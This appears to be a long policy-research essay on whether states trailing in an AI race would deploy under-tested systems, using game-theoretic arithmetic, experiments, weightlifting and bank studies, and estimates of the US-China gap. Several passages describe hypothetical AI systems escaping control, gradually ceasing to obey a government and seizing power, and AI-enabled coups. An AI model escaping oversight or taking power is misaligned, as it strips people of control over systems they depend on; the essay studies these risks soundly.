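Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes the opposite, that a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory hopes to gain. In an illustrative calculation, three laboratories racing at the same pace take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. Each laboratory races because it gets the full benefit of a better chance of winning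 but bears only part of the added danger. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly. Because all three move at the same pace, the calculation can't show whether a laboratory that fell behind would take more risk than the others.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

A company or state may join a reckless race even if it isn't behind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number, the companies keep racing even though reaching AGI first has a negative expected value for them.

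Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race. As an invented example, suppose success is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to everyone else, while a disaster is worth −1 to everyone. If the winner has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, winning is worth 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, while losing to a rival with the same odds is worth −0.6. A company that can't stop the race would therefore rather win it, although it would be better off if nobody raced.

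The same reasoning applies to the one-step version above. Suppose that if the trailing state waits, the leading state's own system causes a disaster with probability *b*. Waiting then costs *b* + (1 − *b*)*e* instead of *e*, and deploying is better when

*b* + (1 − *b*)*e* > *d*/(*p* + *d*)

Suppose, as before, that deploying gives the trailing state a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the leading state's system is perfectly safe, the trailing state deploys when *e* is above 0.33. If the leader's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the threshold falls to 0.26, and at 20% it falls to 0.17. Once the leader's chance of causing a disaster exceeds one-third, the trailing state should deploy even if it wouldn't mind losing, because winning would prevent its rival from deploying.

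This last case isn't a gamble for resurrection, since the trailing state isn't trying to avoid a ruinous defeat. But a leading state that wants the trailing state to wait has to convince it that waiting is safe, and cutting corners makes the trailing state's gamble more attractive.

### Why the models disagree

Three assumptions explain most of the disagreement between models over whether the trailing side takes more risk. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues isn't in the table because its main result is about the number of companies, while the others compare positions in the race.

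| Model | Who is racing? | Can a side win from behind? | Can the weaker side's system cause disaster? | Does the race end? | When is risk highest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | States | Yes | Yes | Yes | When a capable side trails and enmity is high |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Unspecified teams | No | No | Yes | When known capabilities are close |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | States | Yes, by luck | Only if it wins, except in an extension | Yes | When known capabilities are close and small leads are decisive |
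| Roussel and colleagues | States | Yes | Only if it wins | Yes | When enmity is high enough for both to race |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Companies | It can catch up and overtake | No, unless it takes the lead | Only in disaster | When companies race far beyond the safety threshold |

A gamble has no purpose for a side that can't win from behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the trailing team can't win and can only frighten its rival. Whether a trailing state could win an AI race depends on why it is behind. Skipping tests wouldn't give a state the computer chips it lacks, but if its system is almost ready, skipping them might save just enough time to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter less in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more once the path is clear. By their formula, the temptation to gamble would be strongest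 somewhere between these stages.

The second assumption determines whether a trailing state's gamble endangers anyone else. In their extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the losing state's tests contribute to a disaster too. The overall risk rises because each state's precautions protect it less when the other's carelessness can also cause a disaster. But when enmity is below its maximum, the weakest states become more careful, because they will probably lose anyway and would prefer a peaceful defeat to a disaster. The greater danger comes from moderately capable states. This fits *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which describes a trailing state that is close enough to hope it can still win.

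It seems unlikely that only the most advanced AI system could be dangerous. Once a system is capable enough to escape control or cause great damage, a lack of testing could make it more dangerous than a more advanced one elsewhere. The leading state might use its superior systems to limit the damage, though nobody knows how well that would work. If it worked very well, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption would be closer to the truth.

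The companies in that model also have less to lose than a state would. They care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies cared about the wider harm. The two authors suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But in their model, falling behind only reduces a company's profits, while a state might fear that its rival would dominate it permanently.

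That fear depends on whether the race has an end. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the first success settles the matter for good, which is why a trailing state can feel that it must act now. If the race continues, a state that waits may recover later, as in RAND's scenarios. Suppose waiting gives the trailing state a chance *w* of winning safely, and a failed gamble leaves that chance intact. Waiting now costs (1 − *w*)*e*, so deploying is better when

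*e* > *d*/[(*p* + *d*)(1 − *w*)]

With the same 20% and 10% as before, a 25% chance of recovery raises the enmity threshold from 0.33 to 0.44, and a 50% chance raises it to 0.67. If the chance of recovery is two-thirds or more, the state should wait at any enmity below 1.

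## Would a leader gamble if the catastrophe would strike the leader too?

Unlike a bank's owners, a leader whose gamble on AI fails might die along with everyone else. Perhaps that risk would make leaders as careful as anyone could want.

The physicist Max Tegmark makes a version of this objection, which Mateusz quotes in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Tegmark calls the race to build the most powerful AI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because both sides lose massively if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. If a finished system would almost certainly kill everyone, the objection succeeds, and only a leader who misunderstood the danger would build one. The harder case is a system that will probably achieve nothing, but has a small chance of winning the race and some chance of causing a disaster.

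### Different limits for leader and nation

In the one-step version of the race, a trailing state should deploy if *e* > *d*/(*p* + *d*), where *p* is the chance of winning and *d* the chance of disaster. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *d* gives the same condition in a more useful form:

*d*/*p* < *e*/(1 − *e*)

The left side is the chance of disaster for each unit of chance of winning. The right side is the most that the decider should accept. With a 5% chance of winning, the limits are:

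| Enmity (*e*) | *e*/(1 − *e*) | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 95% |

The leader and the nation can have different values of *e*, because a rival's victory may hurt one much more than the other. Suppose *e* is 0.2 for the nation, which would be poorer and less influential after losing, and 0.9 for its leader, who expects a coup. The nation should accept at most a 1.25% chance of disaster, while the leader would accept up to 45%. If the chance of disaster is between those limits, the leader gains from a deployment that harms the nation.

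| Chance of disaster | Change in the nation's expected payoff | Change in the leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.002 | +0.044 |
| 10% | −0.070 | +0.035 |
| 40% | −0.310 | +0.005 |
| 50% | −0.390 | −0.005 |

At 40%, the leader accepts a large chance of dying for an almost worthless improvement, and the nation's expected loss rises from 0.20 to 0.51. The leader does care about the disaster, and refuses at 50%. But a disaster would add only 0.1 to the loss of a leader who already expects to lose 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the nation.

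The insolvent bank's owners had nothing left to lose. A leader is in that position only if *e* is 1, which means the leader expects defeat to be about as bad as death. *Safety Not Guaranteed* excludes this case by assuming that *e* is below 1. Its example is two rival leaders who would each rather see the other dominate the world than see both countries annihilated in a nuclear war. The assumption is sensible for most leaders, but weaker for one who expects the victors to execute them.

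If *e* were above 1, the leader would prefer a disaster to defeat and would deploy even with no chance of winning. The leader would then be acting out of spite or despair rather than hope of recovery.

### How bad would defeat be for the leader?

An *e* of 0.9 is very high. Suppose a leader counts dying in a disaster as a loss of 1, prison as 0.7, exile as 0.5 and only losing office as 0.3. Weighted by what happened to the leaders forced out in Goemans's data, the average loss is about 0.6. A leader certain of irregular removal after losing the race would therefore have an *e* of about 0.6 and accept up to a 7.5% chance of disaster. If losing the race led to irregular removal only half the time, and the leader otherwise lost nothing, *e* would be 0.3 and the limit about 2.1%, not far above the nation's.

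The weights are invented, but reasonable changes to them would not bring most leaders close to 0.9. To come close, a leader would have to be almost certain of irregular removal and regard exile or prison as nearly as bad as death. A ruler with many enemies and nowhere to flee might meet both conditions.

Caring about other people lowers *e* further, because it makes the disaster worse relative to defeat. A leader might expect execution after defeat, but think that a disaster that also killed their family and destroyed their country would be three times as bad as execution alone. Defeat would then be a third as bad as the disaster, so even this leader would accept at most a 2.5% chance of disaster.

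Concern for reputation is less reliable. A leader who wants future generations to admire them has a reason to avoid extinction. But the same leader may find it unbearable to be remembered as the person who lost, and may think it more honourable to gamble and fail than to surrender. Hitler's order in 1945 to destroy Germany's infrastructure shows that a defeated leader may not care at all what happens to the nation.

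The engineers and officials who would have to carry out the deployment share the danger but usually not the leader's fear of a coup, whereas a general in a war may expect to lose their position along with the leader. If *e* is 0.3 for the engineers and officials, they should object to any chance of disaster above about 2%. Their objections might not stop the deployment, though. The safety officers at the R-16 launch site knew the rules but didn't enforce them on Nedelin.

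Mateusz gives a reason to think that losing would be less harmful, and winning less likely, than people assume. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to achieve its aims. If a lead in AI doesn't let one state dictate to another, coming second is less of a disaster for the nation or its leader. Mateusz also points out that an AI system might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation but not to give any one country lasting supremacy. Deploying such a system would carry a high *d* and a very low *p*. If the chance of winning were 1% instead of 5%, even a leader with an *e* of 0.9 should refuse any chance of disaster above 9%.

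### Disasters that a leader could survive

The calculations so far assume that a disaster is equally fatal to everyone, but many disasters would be small enough for a head of government to survive. *Safety Not Guaranteed* mentions past accidents such as the escape of pathogens from Soviet biological weapons laboratories and the theft of American cyberweapons by criminals. It also mentions possible future disasters, such as terrorists obtaining a weapon of mass destruction.

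Leaders can also avoid blame. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, the authorities said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Leonid Brezhnev stayed in office until he died in 1982. After an AI disaster, a leader could blame a company or claim that a rival had sabotaged the system. The sabotage claim might be hard to disprove, because covert attacks on AI projects are a real possibility, as Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

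The chance of survival greatly affects how much risk a leader would accept. The leader with an *e* of 0.6 would accept a 7.5% chance of a disaster that was sure to kill them. If four out of five disasters instead left this leader no worse off than defeat would, only one in five would add to the leader's expected loss, so the limit would be five times as high, at 37.5%. If every disaster left the leader no worse off than defeat, there would be no limit to the risk they would accept, and they would be in the same position as the bank's owners.

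The objection that a leader would share in the catastrophe therefore holds for a disaster that would kill everyone, but it is much weaker for one that would kill a million people and leave the government safe in its bunker. A leader choosing between AI deployments might even prefer the second kind of danger to the first, though the nation would want neither.

Delay can protect a leader too. A coup could come within months of a humiliation, but a badly tested system might run for years before its faults caused serious harm. An elderly ruler might be dead by then, and an elected one would probably have retired. The risk of disaster wouldn't restrain such leaders much unless they cared about what happened after them.

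### Harm that neither calculation includes

Even the nation's limit of 1.25% is based only on harm to that nation. Other countries would suffer too, but they have no say in the decision.

Suppose a disaster would do ten times as much harm to the rest of the world as to the trailing state. Winning would still be worth 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, to the nation. Each percentage point of disaster risk would subtract 0.108 instead of 0.008, so the highest acceptable chance of disaster would fall from 1.25% to about 0.09%. The limit would be lower still if the calculation included what the leading state would lose if the gamble succeeded.

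A leader whose interests matched the nation's could therefore still accept more than ten times the danger that would be acceptable if everyone counted. Preventing coups or guaranteeing leaders a safe retirement would not reduce that difference. Neither calculation includes people who have not been born. Some citizens care a great deal about later generations, and the nation's *e* already reflects that concern, but those generations would lose far more in a disaster that ended humanity than anyone alive to make the choice.

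### When losing control means losing power

A ruler may have more reason than a citizen to fear an AI system that disobeys. Suppose a government gives a system control of its ministries and police, and the system gradually stops following the ruler's instructions. Many citizens might hardly notice if food still reaches the shops and nobody gets hurt, but the ruler would have lost power. Some outcomes are therefore disasters for the ruler but not for the nation, which makes *d* higher for the ruler.

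The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators are especially vulnerable to takeover by an AI. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI system that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it might need to manipulate only one person. Harari has also said that the only thing missing for such a takeover is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. A paranoid dictator who distrusts both ministers and AI would therefore have some protection.

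But the fear of losing power to an AI system can restrain only rulers who expect to keep power otherwise, and these rulers mostly have little reason to gamble anyway. Suppose a ruler counts losing power to an AI system as a loss of 0.9. A secure dictator, who would stay in office after losing the race, might count defeat as a loss of only 0.1. With a 5% chance of winning, this dictator should accept at most about a 0.6% chance that the system will take over. A ruler who expects a coup after defeat, and counts that as a loss of 0.9 too, loses nothing extra if an AI system takes power instead. This ruler would accept any chance of a takeover that did no other harm.

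China is the best-documented example of an authoritarian government worrying about AI. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was taking extraordinary steps to control AI out of fear for Communist Party rule, partly because chatbots might lead people to question the Party. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, finds that the Party worries most about its control of politics. Chinese regulators have also planned for AI escaping human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), but most of the political worry seems to be about what AI tells citizens or how enemies use it.

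These fears affect a race in different ways. A government that fears disloyal chatbots has a reason to test its systems before releasing them, though it might test for political loyalty and miss other dangers. A government that fears hostile AI from abroad may want stronger systems as soon as possible. Only the fear that its own most capable system will disobey gives a government a direct reason to hold that system back.

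A desire for control may also weaken when a state falls behind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that China's rulers tend to regulate technology flexibly when they feel technologically vulnerable and reassert control when they feel strong. The Journal's report, in the version published in Mint, adds that officials didn't want to regulate so heavily that China was stuck in second place. If this is typical, rulers would worry least about control when they were most tempted to gamble. But these rules mostly cover companies and online content, and a ruler might loosen them while keeping tight control of anything connected to the army.

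Rulers also have to worry about who controls an obedient AI system. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how one person with exclusive access to very capable AI could develop autonomous weapons without workers who might expose the plan, or hack military robots to take control of them. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so the plotter might need only a fraction of a country's forces. A ruler who understood this would be reluctant to let a general or a company director rush such a system into use.

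The same possibility could give the ruler a personal reason to deploy the system. Soldiers can join a plot or refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler might expect machines to do neither. A leader of a mixed regime who fears their own officers could then gain from the system even if the state still lost the AI race, because the leader would need fewer people's support to stay in office. This reduces the leader's loss from a failed attempt in the arithmetic and makes deployment more attractive. The leader gains this advantage only if the system is obedient, which the skipped tests would have checked.

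Leaders have given up some control before to improve their chances in a war. *Safety Not Guaranteed* recounts how President Dwight Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they couldn't reach him in time. He knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". He kept the decision secret, so he can't have meant it to deter an invasion. But Eisenhower had no reason to think his commanders would use this authority to remove him from office, while a dictator might worry that a machine given similar authority would do so.

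### Gambling or mistaken?

Nobody knows the true value of *d* for an untested AI system, so a leader has to act on a guess. Mueller argues that what decision-makers believe about the technology shapes how they behave, whatever it can really do. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 20% and the chance of winning is 5%. Three leaders might deploy the same system for different reasons:

| Leader's *e* | Highest chance of disaster the leader would accept | Chance the leader believes in | Would the truth change the decision? |
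|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 3% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 45% | 20% | No |
| 0.9 | 45% | 3% | No |

The leader who believes the chance is 20% is gambling, and the other two are mistaken. Correcting the mistake would stop only the leader with an *e* of 0.5, because the other mistaken leader would gamble even without the mistake.

A leader who thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 39% should use the average, 20%, when deciding whether to deploy. But a leader who wants to deploy may dwell on the 1%, especially if advisers know which answer the leader wants. Such a leader can move gradually from knowingly taking a gamble to wrongly believing that the danger is small, with no clear moment when the belief changed. Germany's commanders in 1917, who partly believed the navy's forecast, may have been somewhere in between.

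Refusing to run more tests doesn't settle the question either. A leader with an *e* of 0.9 has little reason to run a test that takes time. Only a result above 45% would change their mind, and a written warning would help their opponents if things went wrong. A leader who sincerely believes the system is safe may also skip the test because it seems unnecessary.

Outsiders could try to learn whether a leader is gambling by showing the leader evidence of the danger and watching the response. But the evidence is likely to come from the leading state or its companies, which benefit if the trailing state waits. When the American AI company Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's Global Times attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic, in the words of a Straits Times headline. A leader who ignores a rival's warning may be gambling, or may assume that the rival is lying.

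Better safety research can also lead a leader to deploy when the leader is neither mistaken nor desperate. A leader who would accept a 5% chance of disaster would not deploy a system with an 8% chance. If researchers reduce that chance to 4%, the leader deploys, and the danger people face rises from zero to 4%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts this kind of risk compensation with autonomous weapons, which major militaries had held back partly for fear of horrific accidents.

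In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is a long stretch of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states are likely to misjudge one another. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable because rivals would come to share an understanding of the risks. That understanding might well help a leader who underestimates *d*. But if a leader already knows the risk and fears defeat almost as much as death, a faster race could make matters worse by bringing defeat closer.

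## Do people and firms that fall behind take more risk?

Some people and firms that fall behind do take more risk, but the evidence is weaker and more mixed than the theory suggests. In an experiment built around an AI race, people copied their opponents more reliably than they reacted to falling behind. Weightlifters take bigger risks when they are just behind the leaders, while troubled American banks mostly become more careful.

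### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

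Players also earned a few points each round, and choosing Unsafe earned them 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the opponent did. But it also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. That chance was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race faced no setback and kept the points they had earned in each round.

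A player who was certain to lose had no reason to choose Safe, because Unsafe paid more and its risk fell only on winners. This truncated downside should have made gambling look attractive to anyone far behind.

But in the 90% group, winning could be worse than losing. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, and one player always chooses Unsafe while the other chooses Safe once and then Unsafe. The winner earns 118.4 points but has only a 10% chance of keeping them, which is worth about 12 points on average, while the loser keeps 16.6 for certain. Some players in this group may have been content to stay behind.

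Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose it 56% of the time. They also expected choices in a separate gambling task to predict how people would play, but those choices did not.

The group with a 10% maximum, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other personal characteristics.

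### Did falling behind make players reckless?

Fernández Domingos and Han found the result in the title through exploratory analysis, after their predictions had failed. They analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward, and let the effect of a player's position depend on what both players had just done.

The study's main estimate of the effect of position applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. In that case, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 57% of the time if they were one step further behind. The *p*-value, the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if position made no difference, was 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. When the analysis left out what each player had chosen in the first round, the estimate fell to 56% and the *p*-value rose to 0.113.

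Adding up their estimates gives the effect of position in the other situations too:

| Player's last move | Opponent's last move | Chance of choosing Unsafe if one step further behind (50% otherwise) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 57% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 52% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 46% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 45% |

After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were less likely to choose it again the further behind they were. In a simpler analysis, which assumed that position had the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but that result was not significant either.

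The experiment also can't separate the effect of being behind from the effect of having a cautious character. Everyone started level and moved forward by a fixed amount, so a player could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than their opponent. A full step behind meant two more Safe rounds. Giving one player in each pair a head start at random would be a much better test.

The opponent's last move was a stronger predictor. A player's chance of choosing Unsafe rose from 50% to about 65% if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe instead of Safe (*p* = 0.002). But some of this increase may reflect differences between pairs, since two bold players would both choose Unsafe often without copying each other. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for such differences, the chance rose only to 57%, and neither the opponent's move nor the player's position was quite statistically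 significant.

The title is therefore too strong. "Drives" implies a cause, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their estimates as causal. The experiment gives some evidence that people match a reckless rival, but only a hint that falling behind makes them reckless. Matching a rival is not gambling for resurrection, because a player who is level or ahead can do it too.

### Language models playing the same game

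In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race instead of people. They first repeated the analysis of the human data and got almost exactly the published numbers, so the weak result for position does not come from a calculation error.

The seven models in their main comparison behaved very differently. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Pham and colleagues also measured how much each piece of information helped to predict the next choice. For people, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14%. For GPT-5-nano, the opponent's last move accounted for 4% and the gap for 44%.

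In races with three to five players, the effect of position depended on the instructions. In some races the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, and in others it gave no personality at all. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe:

| Model and instructions | First or tied for first | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no personality | 20% | 30% | 33% |
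| GPT-5-nano, fond of risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no personality | 84% | 85% | 87% |

The first row looks like gambling by players who are behind, and the second looks like the opposite. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal is mechanical, because a model that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so is more likely to be ahead. The same problem affects the human results.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time.

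These results are poor evidence of how a head of government would behave. They are more useful as a warning to anyone who wants to simulate a rival state with language models. Changing the personality in the prompt from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If an official told a model to play a desperate rival, its choices would mostly reflect that instruction.

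### Role-playing the end of a race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as the United States, China and large technology companies while AI advances over several turns. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators noticed over 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

The organisers report that in "quite a few games" the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. Sometimes it used a cyberattack to halt or steal the leader's work, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The games made the organisers more worried that a state losing a race would start a war.

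These attacks resemble preventive war more than the deployment of a less-vetted system. Teams also deployed dangerous systems, but not only when they were behind. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, and each then rolled dice to find out whether its system was safe. The organisers offered almost every team that got this far the choice to wait because of safety concerns, and none did. If every team deploys, the games can't show that falling behind makes deployment more likely.

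Players representing China tended to take safety seriously, even though American companies had an advantage in attracting talent. This might suggest that a weaker side can be careful, though the players came mostly from Europe and the United States, and their choices may reflect how they imagine China more than how its government would act.

The games are weak evidence in other ways too. The organisers designed the game, decided the results of many of the players' actions and then reported their own impressions. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. A player who destroys the world on the last turn also faces no real consequences. But at least 39 of the games included experts in AI or people training to work in the field, so ignorance of the danger probably doesn't explain why nobody waited.

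### Weightlifters just behind the front

Weightlifting is a good setting for studying risk because athletes must announce the weight before they attempt it. A heavier weight brings a better score if they lift it, but they are more likely to fail. Researchers can so see both how much risk an athlete chose and whether the lift succeeded.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006, with 41,550 observations in total. Each lifter gets six attempts in a competition and often changes rank between them, by about six places on average, so the study could compare the same person's choices at different ranks in the same competition. Some of these changes are due to luck, because even strong lifters often fail. That makes the study a better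 test than the AI race experiment, where a player's position depended entirely on the players' own choices.

Athletes in sixth place announced weights about 1.8 kg heavier than they would have in first place, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and beyond seventeenth place athletes took no more risk than the leaders. Medals go only to the top three, so an athlete in sixth could realistically win one by lifting a little more, whereas someone in twentieth probably couldn't.

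This is close to what *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts for states, which is that the most risk comes from a side that is behind but near enough to catch up. It also counts against a simple version of prospect theory, which predicts that the athletes furthest behind will take the most risk.

An athlete attempting the same weight was also at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think the most likely reason is that pressure harms performance. If something similar happens in an AI race, the people working for the leading state may make more mistakes, even though they have less reason to gamble.

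Some sporting contests do not show this pattern. Theory predicts that a team behind after the first of two stages will take more risk in the second because it has nothing to lose. *Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two Stage Tournaments* examines professional teams in such contests, and its results did not support the prediction.

### Banks that pulled back

The evidence on banks comes from an even larger sample and suggests the opposite. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed American banks were mostly cautious, using data on 15,915 banks from 1985 to 1994 and 8,131 from 2005 to 2014. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the weakest tenth both for equity (what would be left for the owners after paying the bank's debts) as a share of assets and for how large a run of unusually bad results it could absorb.

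The distressed banks were about 18 or 19 percentage points more likely than other banks to fail within three years, when the average failure rate was about 2%. Yet in the year after a bank became distressed, its equity rose by about 0.8% of its assets in the first period and 0.55% in the second. Its earnings also became steadier, and it held fewer bad loans. Distressed banks still became more cautious during the financial crisis of the late 2000s, when raising money was harder, but the response was only about half as strong.

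Tighter regulation is one possible explanation. In 1991 Congress told regulators to step in earlier, partly to stop weak banks from gambling. But distressed banks behaved much the same before and after the change, which suggests that other pressures also restrained them.

But many of these banks were weak rather than insolvent. In the first period, a bank with equity of just over 6% of its assets could be in the weakest tenth, so its owners still had plenty to lose.

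Some studies of banks in worse trouble do find more risk-taking. Ben-David and colleagues cite work by Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen, who found that banks tended to move into riskier assets after their share price slumped. They also cite Baldursson and Portes, who found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own owners and other big borrowers after markets seized up in August 2007. The Icelandic case is hard to interpret because lending to the owners of a failing bank also looks like the looting that Akerlof and Romer described.

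Risk can also fall on average while a few banks gamble. If nine distressed banks each cut their risk by 10% and a tenth raises its risk by 50%, risk falls by 4% on average, even though the tenth bank has done exactly what the theory predicts. A year after the original study, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) allowed for this in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, concluding that incentives to take risks do not dominate the behaviour of distressed banks "on average".

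### Is a trailing state more like an athlete or a bank?

Weightlifters compete for rank, so an athlete in sixth place can't win a medal by being careful unless others fail. A distressed bank can recover without beating its rivals, by lending less and rebuilding its capital. A study of Italian banks that Ben-David and colleagues cite found that the ones that recovered had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. The weightlifters' need to beat rivals probably explains much of why the two groups behave differently.

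A trailing state could be in the position of either the athlete or the banks. If its leader believes that the first state to build very powerful AI will dominate the rest, only rank matters, as it does for the athlete. If its leader mainly wants the country to stay secure and prosperous, coming second may be good enough, and caution can work as it did for the banks. The leader's beliefs about what winning would bring may therefore matter more than how far behind the state is.

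These findings are hard to apply to states, mainly because the stakes were so much smaller. The prize in the AI race experiment was £2, and a setback affected only the player who suffered it. A weightlifter who fails an attempt usually has another. None of these studies involved people for whom defeat meant prison or death, where the theory predicts the strongest effect, and none involved a gamble that could kill millions of people. We can't tell from these studies whether larger stakes would make people more careful or more desperate.

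Governments also decide in groups, as do banks, which were the most cautious of the cases here. Directors, regulators and depositors can all restrain a reckless bank manager. A leader who has to persuade a cabinet and a legislature may face similar restraint, while a dictator may decide almost as freely as a single player in an experiment. But groups can also push a leader toward risk, as Germany's commanders did in 1917 when they pressed a doubtful chancellor into the submarine campaign.

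Finally, athletes have years of practice at judging what they can lift, whereas a leader would be making this choice for the first time, without knowing the chances of success or disaster. Even if each trailing state were unlikely to gamble, the chance that at least one would could be much higher. If three states each had a 10% chance of gambling and decided independently, that chance would be about 27%.

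## Are the states now behind in AI gambling?

No trailing state appears to be gambling for resurrection in late 2026, although a government could hide such a gamble. China is the only one close enough to the United States for a gamble to make much sense. Its companies release capable models with weak safeguards, but ordinary commercial pressures can explain most of that. The United States, which is ahead, has made one of the bluntest official arguments for putting speed before safety.

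### How far behind is China?

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many AI tests into one scale. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven months on average.

Testers disagree about the current gap, partly because they use different tests. In April 2026 the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of two months. On a well-known science test, V4 Pro scored 90%, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's own private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. By CAISI's combined scores, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

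CAISI isn't neutral, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't easily train a model for questions they have never seen.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a smaller gap in hacking when it tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best Chinese ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months across all subjects since January 2026.

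Other comparisons make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between their best models at 2.7%. In October, Park (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was three points behind the best American one on another index. But these are differences in scores, and a few points can take many months to gain.

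The gap may now be widening. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. In November the American government and AI companies moved to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also puts the lead at up to nine months. Both figures are commentators' estimates and less reliable than the test results. All these comparisons cover only models that companies have announced or released, so they miss any that either country is keeping secret.

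### A much larger gap in computing power

China is much further behind in the chips that train and run AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

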